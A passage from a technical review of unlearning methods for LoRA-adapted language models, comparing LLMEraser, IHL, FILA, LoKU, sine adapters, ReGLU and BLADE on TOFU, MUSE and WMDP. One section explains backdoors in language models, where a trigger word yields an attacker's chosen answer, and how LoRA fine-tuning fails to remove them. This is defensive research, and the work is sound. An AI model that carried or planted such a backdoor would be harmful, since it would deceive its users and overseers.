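Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs*, avoid losing whole slices by correcting the adapter's weights directly. Their method, LLMEraser, estimates what the weights would have been if training had never included the deleted examples. It uses influence functions, a technique from statistics for calculating how a fitted model responds to small changes in its data. Suppose training on $n$ examples has brought the adapter's parameters $\Theta$ to a minimum of the average loss. Near that minimum, removing the forget set $F$ should shift the parameters by approximately

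$$\Delta\Theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\nabla_\Theta \ell(x,y).$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the prediction loss on one example, and its gradient measures how sensitive that loss is to each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where the average loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient from one example moves the minimum a long way, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this. The same approach can correct an example instead of deleting it, by using the original example's gradient minus the corrected example's gradient.

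The small number of parameters helps directly here. The Hessian has a row and a column for every trainable parameter, so even for 20 million parameters it would have 400 trillion entries. Ding and colleagues never write it down. They find $\Delta\Theta$ by gradually minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta - b^\top\Delta,$$

where $b$ is the sum of the forget-set gradients divided by $n$. This requires only products of $H$ with a vector, and the cost of each product grows in proportion to the number of trainable parameters rather than its square. In one test, the calculation took about 23 minutes, while retraining the adapter took 15 hours.

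Ding and colleagues tested the correction's accuracy by using Llama-2-7B to recommend books and removing 5% of the training examples. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a suitable item above an unsuitable one. The retrained adapter scored 0.6357, LLMEraser 0.6319 and gradient ascent 0.6187. The original adapter, with nothing deleted, scored 0.6400, so LLMEraser's score was only slightly closer to the retrained adapter's (a gap of 0.0038) than the original's was (0.0043). The test therefore shows that LLMEraser does little damage, but gives little evidence that it deletes anything.

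The tests with corrupted data are more informative because the corruption does visible damage for the correction to repair. Ding and colleagues gave 40% of the training examples wrong labels, then used LLMEraser to correct them. On a test of misleading visual cues, the corrupted model scored 0.71, the corrected one 0.81, and one retrained on clean data 0.84. On a test of whether a model invents relationships between objects in a picture, correction raised accuracy only from 0.54 to 0.56, compared with 0.65 after retraining, but it raised a measure that balances missed and false detections from 0.50 to 0.63.

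LLMEraser is an approximate unlearning method, so it doesn't guarantee the same result as retraining. Its formula assumes that the change to the data is small and that the adapter has been trained to a minimum of its loss. Changing 40% of the labels violates the first assumption. LLMEraser also requires access to the training set, which S3T's switching does not. A developer who needs a guarantee would have to use S3T or retrain.

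Both methods work only if the frozen base model was never trained on the data to be deleted. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests concern only private fine-tuning data, and Ding and colleagues restrict their method to data used only to train the adapter. If the same text was also in the pretraining data, removing its influence from the adapter leaves its influence on the base model unchanged. Such overlap can be hard to rule out because developers often do not publish their pretraining data, and a customer's supposedly private letter may also have appeared on a public website.

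However, the condition excludes most of the cases that made people want unlearning. Newspaper articles, facts about private people on Wikipedia and knowledge of dangerous viruses usually enter a model during pretraining, when all its weights are trainable. These cases have no separate module to switch off, and an influence calculation confined to an adapter covers the wrong parameters. Clean deletion works for organisations that plan for it before they fine-tune, but everyone else has to train an adapter to cancel out knowledge that the frozen weights still contain.

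## The case that training few parameters hinders unlearning

A small adapter may be unable to cancel out knowledge that the frozen weights still contain. Critics of unlearning with LoRA argue that it is slow or incomplete, and that training the adapter long enough to remove the knowledge does more damage than full fine-tuning would. The claim about damage contradicts the usual view of LoRA. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a LoRA-based unlearning method, credits the low-rank bottleneck with "preventing catastrophic weight drift even under aggressive forgetting gradients".

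### Plain LoRA on memorised passages

In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran a preliminary experiment which suggested that LoRA did not help unlearning as they had expected. They had reasoned that its low-rank structure would stabilise training and protect the knowledge that the model should keep.

They tried to make GPT-Neo-125M forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each, drawn at random from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a collection of 20,000 training passages that are easy to extract from a language model. They used the gradient difference loss, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. After every epoch they measured memorisation accuracy, the share of a passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly. They also measured extraction likelihood, the share of ten-token sequences in the model's continuation that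 also occur in the real one. Unlearning counted as successful if both scores fell below their values on unseen text within 20 epochs.

With plain LoRA, the model did not forget enough in that time. When Cha and colleagues trained for more epochs or raised the learning rate to fix this, the model lost much of its ability in reasoning and dialogue. They blame a lack of plasticity, meaning the model cannot change enough in response to training.

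The failure was not universal. In the main experiments, which used several forget sets and ranks from 4 to 32, some LoRA runs passed the test and others failed even at high ranks. At rank 16, LoRA trained between 0.7% and 1.6% of the parameters and gave these averages with gradient difference:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Epochs | Memorisation accuracy | Classification accuracy | Dialogue score | Perplexity |
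|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | None | – | 77.4% | 43.4% | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| | Full | 4.6 | 24.9% | 42.4% | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| | LoRA | 8.6 | 20.6% | 40.8% | 2.5 | 129.4 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | None | – | 92.2% | 49.8% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| | Full | 12.8 | 30.9% | 48.4% | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| | LoRA | 19.3 | 31.4% | 45.0% | 9.7 | 31.8 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | None | – | 93.4% | 52.3% | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| | Full | 8.0 | 28.3% | 51.8% | 12.7 | 17.9 |
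| | LoRA | 14.0 | 20.4% | 45.9% | 6.7 | 61.1 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. LoRA took 1.5 to 1.9 times as many epochs as full fine-tuning and left all three models worse on every measure in the last three columns.

Some of this damage may come from forgetting too much. Cha and colleagues checked for success only at the end of an epoch, so a run could overshoot, and on the smallest and largest models LoRA pushed memorisation accuracy well below the level full fine-tuning reached. The 1.3-billion-parameter model gives a fairer comparison because both methods ended with almost the same memorisation accuracy. Its classification accuracy still fell by 4.8 points with LoRA, compared with 1.4 with full fine-tuning. Perplexity nearly tripled with LoRA and fell slightly with full fine-tuning.

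### Why slow forgetting can do more damage

Cha and colleagues argue that limiting how much the model can change leads to more damage because slow forgetting requires more updates on the forget set, and each update risks overfitting to that set at the expense of everything else.

Gradient ascent makes this worse because it pushes harder as the model forgets. It lowers the score of each token in a passage with a force proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor grows from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. Some passages need more updates than others, and training continues until the average over all 32 is low enough. While the model is still unlearning the slowest passages, training pushes hardest on those it has already forgotten. A constraint that doubles the length of this period roughly doubles the wasted and harmful training.

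There is also a geometric reason. Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss, and suppose that a weight change $\Delta$ does damage of $\frac{h}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the rest of the model, for some constant $h$. To first order, raising the forget loss by $\delta$ requires $g^\top\Delta = \delta$. The least damaging change points along $g$. If $\Delta$ has to stay in a subspace, it can use only $Pg$, the part of the gradient inside that subspace. The smallest possible damage is therefore

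$$\frac{h\delta^2}{2\lVert g\rVert^2}\ \text{ without the restriction, and }\ \frac{h\delta^2}{2\lVert Pg\rVert^2}\ \text{ with it.}$$

If the subspace contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the weight change has to be twice as large to have the same effect, and it does four times the damage. In practice, damage depends on the direction of the change, and LoRA's subspace moves during training, so these ratios may differ. But by any measure of damage, the best restricted solution cannot beat the best unrestricted one, because full fine-tuning can also reach the restricted solution.

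This does not prove that LoRA does more damage in practice, since training rarely finds the best solution. Full fine-tuning with an aggressive loss can damage the model far more than necessary, and restricting the updates may prevent this. Yuan and colleagues' results, in which LoRA prevented several collapses, are consistent with this explanation.

Cha and colleagues' results also show that slow forgetting cannot fully explain the damage to the model. When they changed the adapter's initialization to speed up forgetting, the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed only 7.8 epochs of gradient difference instead of 19.3. Yet its dialogue score fell to 5.5 and its perplexity rose to 54.5, both worse than with plain LoRA. Full fine-tuning of the smallest model with a bounded loss took 17.2 epochs but raised perplexity only from 17.8 to 18.1. Long training seems to be harmful mainly when the loss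 is unbounded.

Defenders of LoRA can therefore blame gradient difference. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) finds that under this loss, weights and gradients grow uncontrollably unless the method limits the size of the weights. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou found that with plain gradient ascent on the same GPT-Neo-125M, LoRA improved dialogue but hurt classification. The choice of loss explains much of the damage, but in Cha and colleagues' experiments plain LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning with both losses. With the bounded loss, the smallest model finished with a perplexity of 32.9 under plain LoRA and 18.1 under full fine-tuning, and the largest with 22.2 and 10.7.

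Another possible defence is that the learning rate did not suit LoRA. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines. This defence is fairly weak here because Cha and colleagues used a fixed rate of 0.0002, which is 20 times Maini and colleagues' rate for full fine-tuning on TOFU (with larger models), and a higher rate was one of the remedies that failed in the preliminary experiment. Still, plain LoRA was the baseline for their own method, and *Learning Rate Matters*, which re-evaluates nine LoRA variants, warns that researchers often demonstrate gains over plain LoRA with fixed or narrowly tuned settings.

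### Larger forget sets

If a small adapter has too few parameters to make the changes that forgetting requires, unlearning should become less effective as the forget set grows. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern on TOFU with Llama-2-7B and rank-8 LoRA.

Their main subject is how an optimiser should combine forgetting and retaining. Joint updating adds the two losses and takes one step on the sum. Alternating updating takes one step to forget and then five to retain. DualOptim+ also alternates, but it splits Adam's running averages into a part that both objectives share and a separate correction for each. Zhong and colleagues tested these schemes with a loss that teaches refusals and one that trains the model towards random guessing, both with a retain loss. The overall score, out of 100, gives equal weight to forgetting and model utility:

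| Loss and updating scheme | 1%, full | 1%, LoRA | 5%, full | 5%, LoRA | 10%, full | 10%, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, joint | 55.7 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| Refusals, alternating | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Refusals, DualOptim+ | 75.0 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 65.9 |
| Random guessing, joint | 77.8 | 85.0 | 77.4 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| Random guessing, alternating | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 81.7 |

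With refusals and alternating updates, LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 2.3 points when forgetting 1% of the authors, 5.4 at 5% and 10.6 at 10%. With DualOptim+, the gaps are 3.4, 3.1 and 7.3 points, widening only between 5% and 10%. For DualOptim+ at 10%, LoRA scores lower than full fine-tuning on both forgetting (62.0 versus 71.0) and utility (69.9 versus 75.5).

Joint updating is the exception, because LoRA prevented much of the severe damage that full fine-tuning did to utility. With refusals at 1%, for example, utility was 73.1 with LoRA and 38.6 with full fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this benefit.

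They explain the widening gap by the "limited degrees of freedom in a low-rank subspace", which they say cannot encode the complex changes that larger unlearning tasks require. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it, because all of these LoRA runs used rank 8. A test would keep the forget set fixed and raise the rank to see whether the gap closes.

Too little training would produce much the same pattern. Every run lasted 300 steps, whatever the size of the forget set, and an alternating run spends 50 of those steps on forgetting. With batches of 128, that is about 32 passes over the 200 questions in the 5% set but 16 over the 400 in the 10% set. Zhong and colleagues give a single learning rate for TOFU, 0.00001, with no separate value for LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* describes using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning as a common mistake that leads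 people to conclude that LoRA works poorly. If LoRA learns more slowly at that rate, it will be the first to run short of steps as the forget set grows.

The joint runs allow a rough check, because all 300 of their steps include the forget loss. With refusals and LoRA, the forgetting score under alternating updates fell from 69.0 at 1% of the authors to 65.6 at 5% and 57.8 at 10%. Under joint updates, it was 66.6, 69.4 and 66.1. A rank-8 adapter could therefore forget 10% of the authors about as well as 1% when it had more forgetting steps. Utility under joint updates fell from 73.1 to 64.9, which could mean that the adapter lacked the capacity to preserve the model's other knowledge. But with random guessing and joint updates, utility didn't fall as the forget set grew and the forgetting score stayed above 93, so rank 8 was evidently enough for that loss.

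Cha and colleagues' TOFU experiments support the same conclusion. They fixed the number of epochs instead of the number of steps, so larger forget sets got more updates. Gradient difference with rank-8 LoRA on Phi-1.5, a small language model, lowered the average probability of the answers to be forgotten from 0.93 to 0.92 for the 1% set, 0.49 for the 5% set and 0.04 for the 10% set. LoRA forgot the larger sets more thoroughly, but utility fell from 0.52 to 0.22. In these experiments, the number of updates affects how much LoRA forgets at least as much as the amount of material does.

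Batch size could also have put LoRA at a disadvantage. In Thinking Machines' experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Zhong and colleagues used batches of 128, which may be large enough for this to matter. A simple shortage of parameters is an unlikely explanation. The *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule that LoRA works well when it has at least as many parameters as there are tokens to learn. Even at 100 tokens each, 400 answers come to 40,000 tokens, while a rank-8 adapter on Llama-2-7B has millions of parameters. The rule concerns learning and may not hold for forgetting, but the adapter exceeds it by a wide margin.

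### Lower utility at similar forgetting

Unlearning with LoRA can also proceed on schedule and still do more damage. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) proposes an unlearning method that needs no retain set. The most specific information in a text, such as names and dates, tends to be in the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict, so the method picks the half of the tokens in each forget text with the lowest probabilities and trains the model to stop producing them. At the other tokens, it trains the model to keep its original predictions, which takes the place of a retain set.

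Hu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA on all attention and MLP matrices, using TOFU's 10% forget set. Forgetting progressed nearly the same way under both methods, but utility settled about 8 points lower (out of 100) with LoRA. They suggest that changing predictions at some tokens while preserving those at neighbouring tokens requires full-rank updates.

This result is harder to attribute to a poor learning rate. Both methods used 0.00001, which is probably too low for LoRA, but too low a rate would normally make the model forget too little, and LoRA forgot about as much as the other method. A higher rate might still have preserved more utility at the same level of forgetting. The batches, at two examples each, were too small to explain the result. Hu and colleagues tried only one rank, so their suggestion about full-rank updates is untested.

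Some of the 8 points may reflect an improvement that LoRA missed rather than harm it did. The initial fine-tuning on TOFU's invented authors makes a model worse at questions about real authors and the world, and SHRED can partly reverse this. In one of Hu and colleagues' breakdowns, unlearning with SHRED raised utility from 0.63 to 0.66. SHRED has no retain set, so its loss doesn't directly repair knowledge outside the forget texts. An adapter might do better with a loss that includes retain data.

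Other comparisons favour LoRA. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), full fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers reduced the retain-set scores of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that processes images and text, to around 0.1 or below, but the scores stayed above 0.5 with LoRA. Hu and colleagues' result is a clear counterexample to the claim that a low rank protects utility, but it does not show that LoRA generally harms utility.

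### Too few directions or too weak an update

These explanations all assume that the adapter is rigid because its rank is low. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that LUNE did worse at ranks 2 and 4 probably because it had too little capacity. But an adapter can also fail because its update is too small or points in the wrong direction.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) makes this case about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker trains into a model so that a trigger, such as a rare word, makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, the unintended loss of earlier behaviour while a model learns something new. LoRA weakens backdoors less than full fine-tuning does, and most earlier researchers blamed its low rank.

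Luong and Chen analyse a linear classifier with weights $W$ and a LoRA update $s\,\Delta W$, where $s = \alpha/r$ is the usual scale. Let $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$, which give the most that each matrix can stretch an input. The update overcomes the backdoor when

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{cl}} - \rho_{\mathrm{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

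Here $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is how strongly the backdoor favours the attacker's answer, $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}$ is how strongly the update favours the correct answer on clean input, and $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is how much the trigger can disturb the update's effect. The formula requires $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}$ to exceed $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$. It constrains the update's size and direction, and for any single input even a rank-one update can satisfy it.

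In every layer of the language models that Luong and Chen measured, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far smaller than that of the original weights. One reason is that the poisoned models were already good at the new task. A poisoned version of BERT scored 86% on clean test data before any fine-tuning, so LoRA had little left to learn and made only small changes.

Backdoor removal is an imperfect comparison for unlearning. Someone removing a backdoor this way does not know the trigger and has no forget set, whereas an unlearning loss acts directly on the material to be forgotten and can keep enlarging the update. Even so, Luong and Chen's remedy is evidence against low rank being the main obstacle in their setting. They keep the LoRA adapter, train it to depend less on the original weights and to avoid their main directions, and then scale up the finished update. This greatly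 reduces the success rate of backdoor attacks while preserving accuracy on clean data.

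## The case that the loss and the adapter's starting point decide the result

Luong and Chen improved LoRA's removal of backdoors without adding trainable parameters. Several unlearning methods are based on a similar idea. Their designers argue that small adapters fail because the loss is unbounded or because the adapter starts from random directions, and that both problems can be fixed without training more parameters.

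### The inverted hinge loss

Cha and colleagues begin with what gradient ascent does to a single prediction. A language model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next in the forget text, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq t).$$

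Gradient ascent lowers $\log p_t$ by reducing the true token's score in proportion to $1-p_t$ and raising every other token's score in proportion to its probability $p_v$. The reduction does not weaken as $p_t$ falls, so the loss has no lower bound. The increases are spread over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in the sentence.

Their replacement, the inverted hinge loss (IHL), compares the true token with its strongest competitor. If $p_*$ is the highest probability among the other tokens, the loss at one position is

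$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IHL}} = 1 + p_t - p_*.$$

This loss lies between 0 and 2. Its derivative is $p_t(1-p_t+p_*)$ with respect to the true token's score, $-p_*(1-p_*+p_t)$ with respect to the competitor's, and $p_v(p_*-p_t)$ with respect to any other token's.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model has memorised the sentence "Her brother lives in Oslo". The table shows how each loss pushes the scores before and after the model has forgotten "Oslo".

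| Token | Probability before | Gradient ascent | IHL | Probability after | Gradient ascent | IHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.02 |
| Paris | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.30 | 0.89 | +0.89 | +0.11 |
| seven | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.09 |

At first, both losses push "Oslo" down about equally hard, but gradient ascent gives a third of its upward push to the ungrammatical "seven", compared with a seventh for IHL. Once the model has forgotten "Oslo", gradient ascent pushes the word down more than three times as hard as before, while IHL has almost stopped pushing.

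A drawback of IHL is that it keeps making the model more confident in "Paris", because the loss reaches zero only when the competitor has a probability of 1. A retrained model, which has never read about this brother, would probably be unsure.

### Starting the adapter from the relevant weights

A bounded loss alone did not make LoRA unlearn as well as full fine-tuning. In Cha and colleagues' experiments on memorised passages, GPT-Neo-1.3B with IHL and a rank-16 adapter used all 20 permitted epochs and still predicted 44.6% of the tokens correctly. Full fine-tuning with the same loss reduced this to 30.4% in 7.6 epochs. Cha and colleagues attribute LoRA's weaker result to the combination of the adapter's random initialisation and its low rank, and they change the initialisation.

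Their initialization method, FILA, fills the adapter with part of the original weight matrix. It chooses that part using Fisher information, which they estimate for each weight as the average squared gradient of the prediction loss over a set of texts. A high value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on those texts. FILA computes this value on the forget set and on the retain set, then divides the first by the second. A high ratio should mark a weight that matters for the forget set but not for the retain set. (The ratio ignores absolute size, however. A weight with values of 0.3 and 0.03 gets a ratio of 10, while one with values of 4 and 2 gets only 2.)

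FILA then looks for the rank-$r$ product $BA$ that best approximates $W$, counting errors more heavily where the ratio is high. To get a solution in one calculation, it gives every weight in a row the same importance. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the square root of each row's total ratio, and let $U_r S_r V_r^\top$ be the $r$ strongest components of $DW$ in its singular value decomposition. The adapter starts from

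$$B = D^{-1}U_r S_r^{1/2}, \qquad A = S_r^{1/2}V_r^\top,$$

and FILA subtracts $BA$ from the frozen matrix so that the model's initial behaviour stays the same. The number of trainable parameters is the same as in plain LoRA.

Cha and colleagues call the combination of IHL, FILA and a retain loss LoKU. The fairest comparison is with full fine-tuning on the same loss:

| Model | Fine-tuning with IHL | Epochs | Memorisation accuracy | Classification accuracy | Dialogue score | Perplexity |
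|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | Full | 17.2 | 29.2% | 42.3% | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| | Plain LoRA | 11.4 | 22.7% | 41.9% | 6.0 | 32.9 |
| | LoKU | 6.0 | 23.9% | 42.2% | 10.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Full | 7.6 | 30.4% | 48.4% | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| | Plain LoRA | 20.0 | 44.6% | 47.1% | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| | LoKU | 13.0 | 29.6% | 48.3% | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Full | 6.6 | 29.3% | 51.8% | 12.9 | 10.7 |
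| | Plain LoRA | 17.8 | 26.7% | 49.6% | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| | LoKU | 10.3 | 28.5% | 49.6% | 10.7 | 16.0 |

LoKU recovers much of what plain LoRA loses. On the two smaller models, it nearly matches full fine-tuning in classification and dialogue. But it doesn't beat full fine-tuning on any of the last three measures, and its perplexity is 33 to 50% higher. On the largest model, it also trails full fine-tuning by 2.2 points in classification.

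The result depends on both the loss and the adapter's starting point. The FILA initialization sped up forgetting on GPT-Neo-1.3B under gradient difference but damaged the model more. Cha and colleagues conclude that FILA simply speeds up whatever the loss is doing, so it speeds up the model's collapse if the loss is unbounded.

Some of this speed may have little to do with choosing relevant weights. Under plain LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so half of the update formula is zero at the first step. FILA starts both matrices from the strongest components of the reweighted matrix $DW$, so the same gradient and learning rate can change the weights much more. A control could start from equally large matrices chosen without using the forget set, but Cha and colleagues report no such test.

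Their results on TOFU are weaker. They tried LoKU on two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, with four ranks and three sizes of forget set. In all 24 combinations, utility stayed within about 0.02 of the original model's. But forget quality reached the 0.05 threshold in only two, both when forgetting 10% of the authors. It was 0.12 on Phi-1.5 at rank 16 and 0.29 on Llama-2-7B at rank 4.

Some of the failures came from forgetting too much. On Llama-2-7B, the rank-16 adapter lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.02, below the retrained model's 0.15, and its forget quality was about 10⁻⁹. Cha and colleagues trained every adapter for five epochs, and in some runs forget quality rose and then fell. Stopping earlier might have improved those runs' results, but in practice there is no retrained model to compare against to decide when to stop.

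### A sine function on the adapter

*Stable Forgetting* keeps the unbounded loss and changes the adapter. Its theory explains why gradient ascent makes weights or gradients grow. The scores are $z = W_L a$, where $W_L$ is the last layer's weight matrix and $a$ is that layer's input. If gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the scores must grow without limit, and so must $W_L$ or $a$. If $a$ grows, so does the gradient for $W_L$, because it is the product of $a$ and the scores' gradient, and the scores' gradient does not shrink to zero during ascent. Earlier layers receive their gradients through $W_L$, so under some further conditions the growth spreads to them.

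These theorems cover pure gradient ascent in a simple feed-forward network, without a retain loss or frozen weights. The paper's measurements suggest that something similar happens in practice. When a rank-4 adapter on Phi-1.5 was trained with gradient difference to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, the gradient norm in the feed-forward (MLP) layers rose to about 100,000 within 1,000 steps. The norms of the feed-forward components reached 280 times their initial value, while those of the attention layers grew far less.

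The proposed remedy replaces the usual correction in the feed-forward layers with

$$W' = W + \sin(\omega BA),$$

applying the sine to each entry separately, with $\omega = 100$. No weight can then change by more than 1. The gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100, and the updates levelled off after about 300 steps.

On TOFU, the main table lists a forget quality of 0.94 for this adapter with no loss of utility, compared with about $10^{-12}$ for LoKU at the same rank. There are three reasons to be cautious about this improvement. First, forget quality averaged 0.72 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so 0.94 is far from typical. Second, the unlearned model's average truth ratio on the forget set was 0.48, the same as the original model's, while the retrained model's was 0.63. Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, so a high score is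 hard to reconcile with these averages. Third, the forget quality reported for Llama 3.1 70B is between 0.42 and 0.48 in a table but between 0.85 and 0.92 in the text.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is also unreliable. For Phi-1.5 at rank 4, the rows labelled full fine-tuning contain the same numbers that Cha and colleagues obtained with rank-4 LoRA, so they can't be used to compare the sine adapter with full fine-tuning on TOFU.

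Even if the improvement is real, boundedness is probably only part of the explanation. Weights in language models are typically a few hundredths in size, so a limit of 1 still allows changes far larger than the weights. Forget quality also improved as $\omega$ rose to about 100, although the sine has the same bound at every frequency. Setting $\omega = 100$ does multiply the adapter's early corrections by about 100, because $\sin(\omega x)$ is approximately $\omega x$ near zero. A high frequency also gives the correction a much higher rank than $BA$ has, as the paper acknowledges.

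Tests of other functions help to separate these effects. Utility was 0.02 with ReLU, which is unbounded, but 0.48 with tanh and 0.47 with the sigmoid, which are bounded like the sine. However, forget quality with tanh and the sigmoid was only about 0.02, below the threshold. (The main table gives 0.34 for tanh, another inconsistency.) Bounding the correction seems to protect utility, and the sine's higher rank or larger early steps may explain its better forgetting.

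In the same paper, an adapter trained with a suitable loss did not need a sine. An ordinary rank-4 adapter, trained towards random guessing with a retain loss, reached a forget quality of 0.79 and kept all of the original utility. Once the adapter had the sine, however, the choice between gradient difference and IHL barely mattered (0.72 compared with 0.73).

On MUSE's news articles, the sine adapter trained 0.06% of Llama-2-7B's parameters and reduced the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles from 63.9 to 5.2. The score for retained knowledge also fell, from 55.2 to 42.1. The retrained model scored 33.1 and 55.0 on the same measures, so the adapter had more than enough capacity to suppress the articles, but it suppressed them more than retraining did and damaged other knowledge.

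### Starting from the model's representations

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, doubt that FILA can find the right weights. A single weight usually helps represent many unrelated concepts (superposition), so weights that matter for the forget set often matter for other things too. Their method, ReGLU, looks for directions in the layers' outputs instead.

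ReGLU first runs a small sample of forget and retain texts through the model and records each layer's output, $h = W_0x$, where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix. It computes the average of $hh^\top$ over each sample, which measures how strongly the outputs point in each direction. With $C_F$ for the forget texts and $C_R$ for the retain texts, it forms

$$C_\Delta = (1-\beta)C_F - \beta C_R,$$

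where $\beta$ sets how much the retain texts count. The $r$ eigenvectors of $C_\Delta$ with the largest eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the adapter starts from $B = Q$ and $A = Q^\top W_0$.

For example, suppose a layer has two output directions. Forget texts have an average squared output of 4 along the first and 9 along the second, while retain texts have 1 and 9. With $\beta = 0.5$, the directions score 1.5 and 0. ReGLU therefore chooses the first direction, even though its forget signal is weaker, because retain texts produce little output along it.

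The adapter can move away from its starting point during training, so ReGLU also adds a penalty, $\lVert B^\top P\rVert_F^2$, where the columns of $P$ are the strongest output directions of the retain texts. The penalty discourages the adapter from writing to those directions but does not prevent it, and it covers only the directions found in the sample. A retain text can still trigger the adapter, but the adapter's effect should mostly fall in directions that such texts seldom use.

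Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU on TOFU and WMDP, using only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B and IHL, ReGLU reached a forget quality of about 0.2 for the 1% set and 0.08 for the 10% set. Both scores pass the threshold, while FILA failed at both sizes. For the 5% set, ReGLU scored only about 0.000004. On Phi-1.5, it passed only for the 1% set.

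On WMDP, the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.7% in biology and 44.5% in cybersecurity. The table gives accuracy after unlearning, where lower is better and guessing scores 25%:

| Adapter | Biology, gradient difference | Cybersecurity, gradient difference | Biology, IHL | Cybersecurity, IHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 58.0% | 37.3% | 54.9% | 39.5% |
| FILA | 59.1% | 41.3% | 60.6% | 37.0% |
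| ReGLU's starting point only | 54.0% | 25.8% | 51.2% | 36.7% |
| ReGLU's penalty only | 44.6% | 36.1% | 54.0% | 36.1% |
| Full ReGLU | 41.8% | 28.4% | 49.7% | 33.1% |

With gradient difference, ReGLU's starting point improves the average of the two scores from 47.7% to 39.9% (lower is better). Adding the penalty to an ordinary LoRA start lowers it to 40.4%, so limiting where the adapter can make changes during training helps about as much. FILA also uses an informed start but does worse than plain LoRA on average with both losses, so such a start doesn't always help.

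The table also shows that gradient difference, an unbounded loss, produces more forgetting than IHL when combined with ReGLU, which complicates the argument against unbounded losses. The checkpoint rule may explain this result, because it excludes the stages of training where an unbounded loss has ruined the model.

ReGLU also prepares the adapter much faster than FILA. For Llama-2-7B and the 10% TOFU set, FILA's preparation took 23 GPU-hours, while ReGLU's took half an hour, or about seven minutes with a faster approximation. FILA computes gradients for the texts, whereas ReGLU only runs them through the model and analyses the outputs.

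Xiao and colleagues omit full fine-tuning, citing Cha and colleagues' finding that LoRA can match or beat it. The GPT-Neo results show that this finding depends heavily on the loss and the model. On the same Zephyr model, RMU had already lowered biology accuracy to 29.3% by training three layers, with little harm to MMLU accuracy, compared with 41.8% for ReGLU. RMU uses a different loss, so the gap may have nothing to do with the number of trainable parameters, but it does show that ReGLU's result could be improved substantially.

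### Changing only the loss

*BLADE* includes a more direct test of the loss. The method trains ordinary rank-16 LoRA adapters with a loss that stops once the model is sufficiently uncertain. If $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a standard measure of its uncertainty, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the loss at each position is

$$\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V - H(p)\big).$$

The highest possible entropy is $\log V$, so $\tau$ sets the fraction of it at which the gradient becomes exactly zero. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also runs several steps that repair performance on the retain set, and it penalises forgetting steps more heavily after that performance has fallen too far.

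In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books from MUSE, with one part of the method changed at a time. The score is the harmonic mean of three measures: forgotten knowledge, removed verbatim text and retained knowledge.

| Version of BLADE | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.823 |
| Entropy loss without a stopping point ($\tau = 1$) | 0.780 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.160 |
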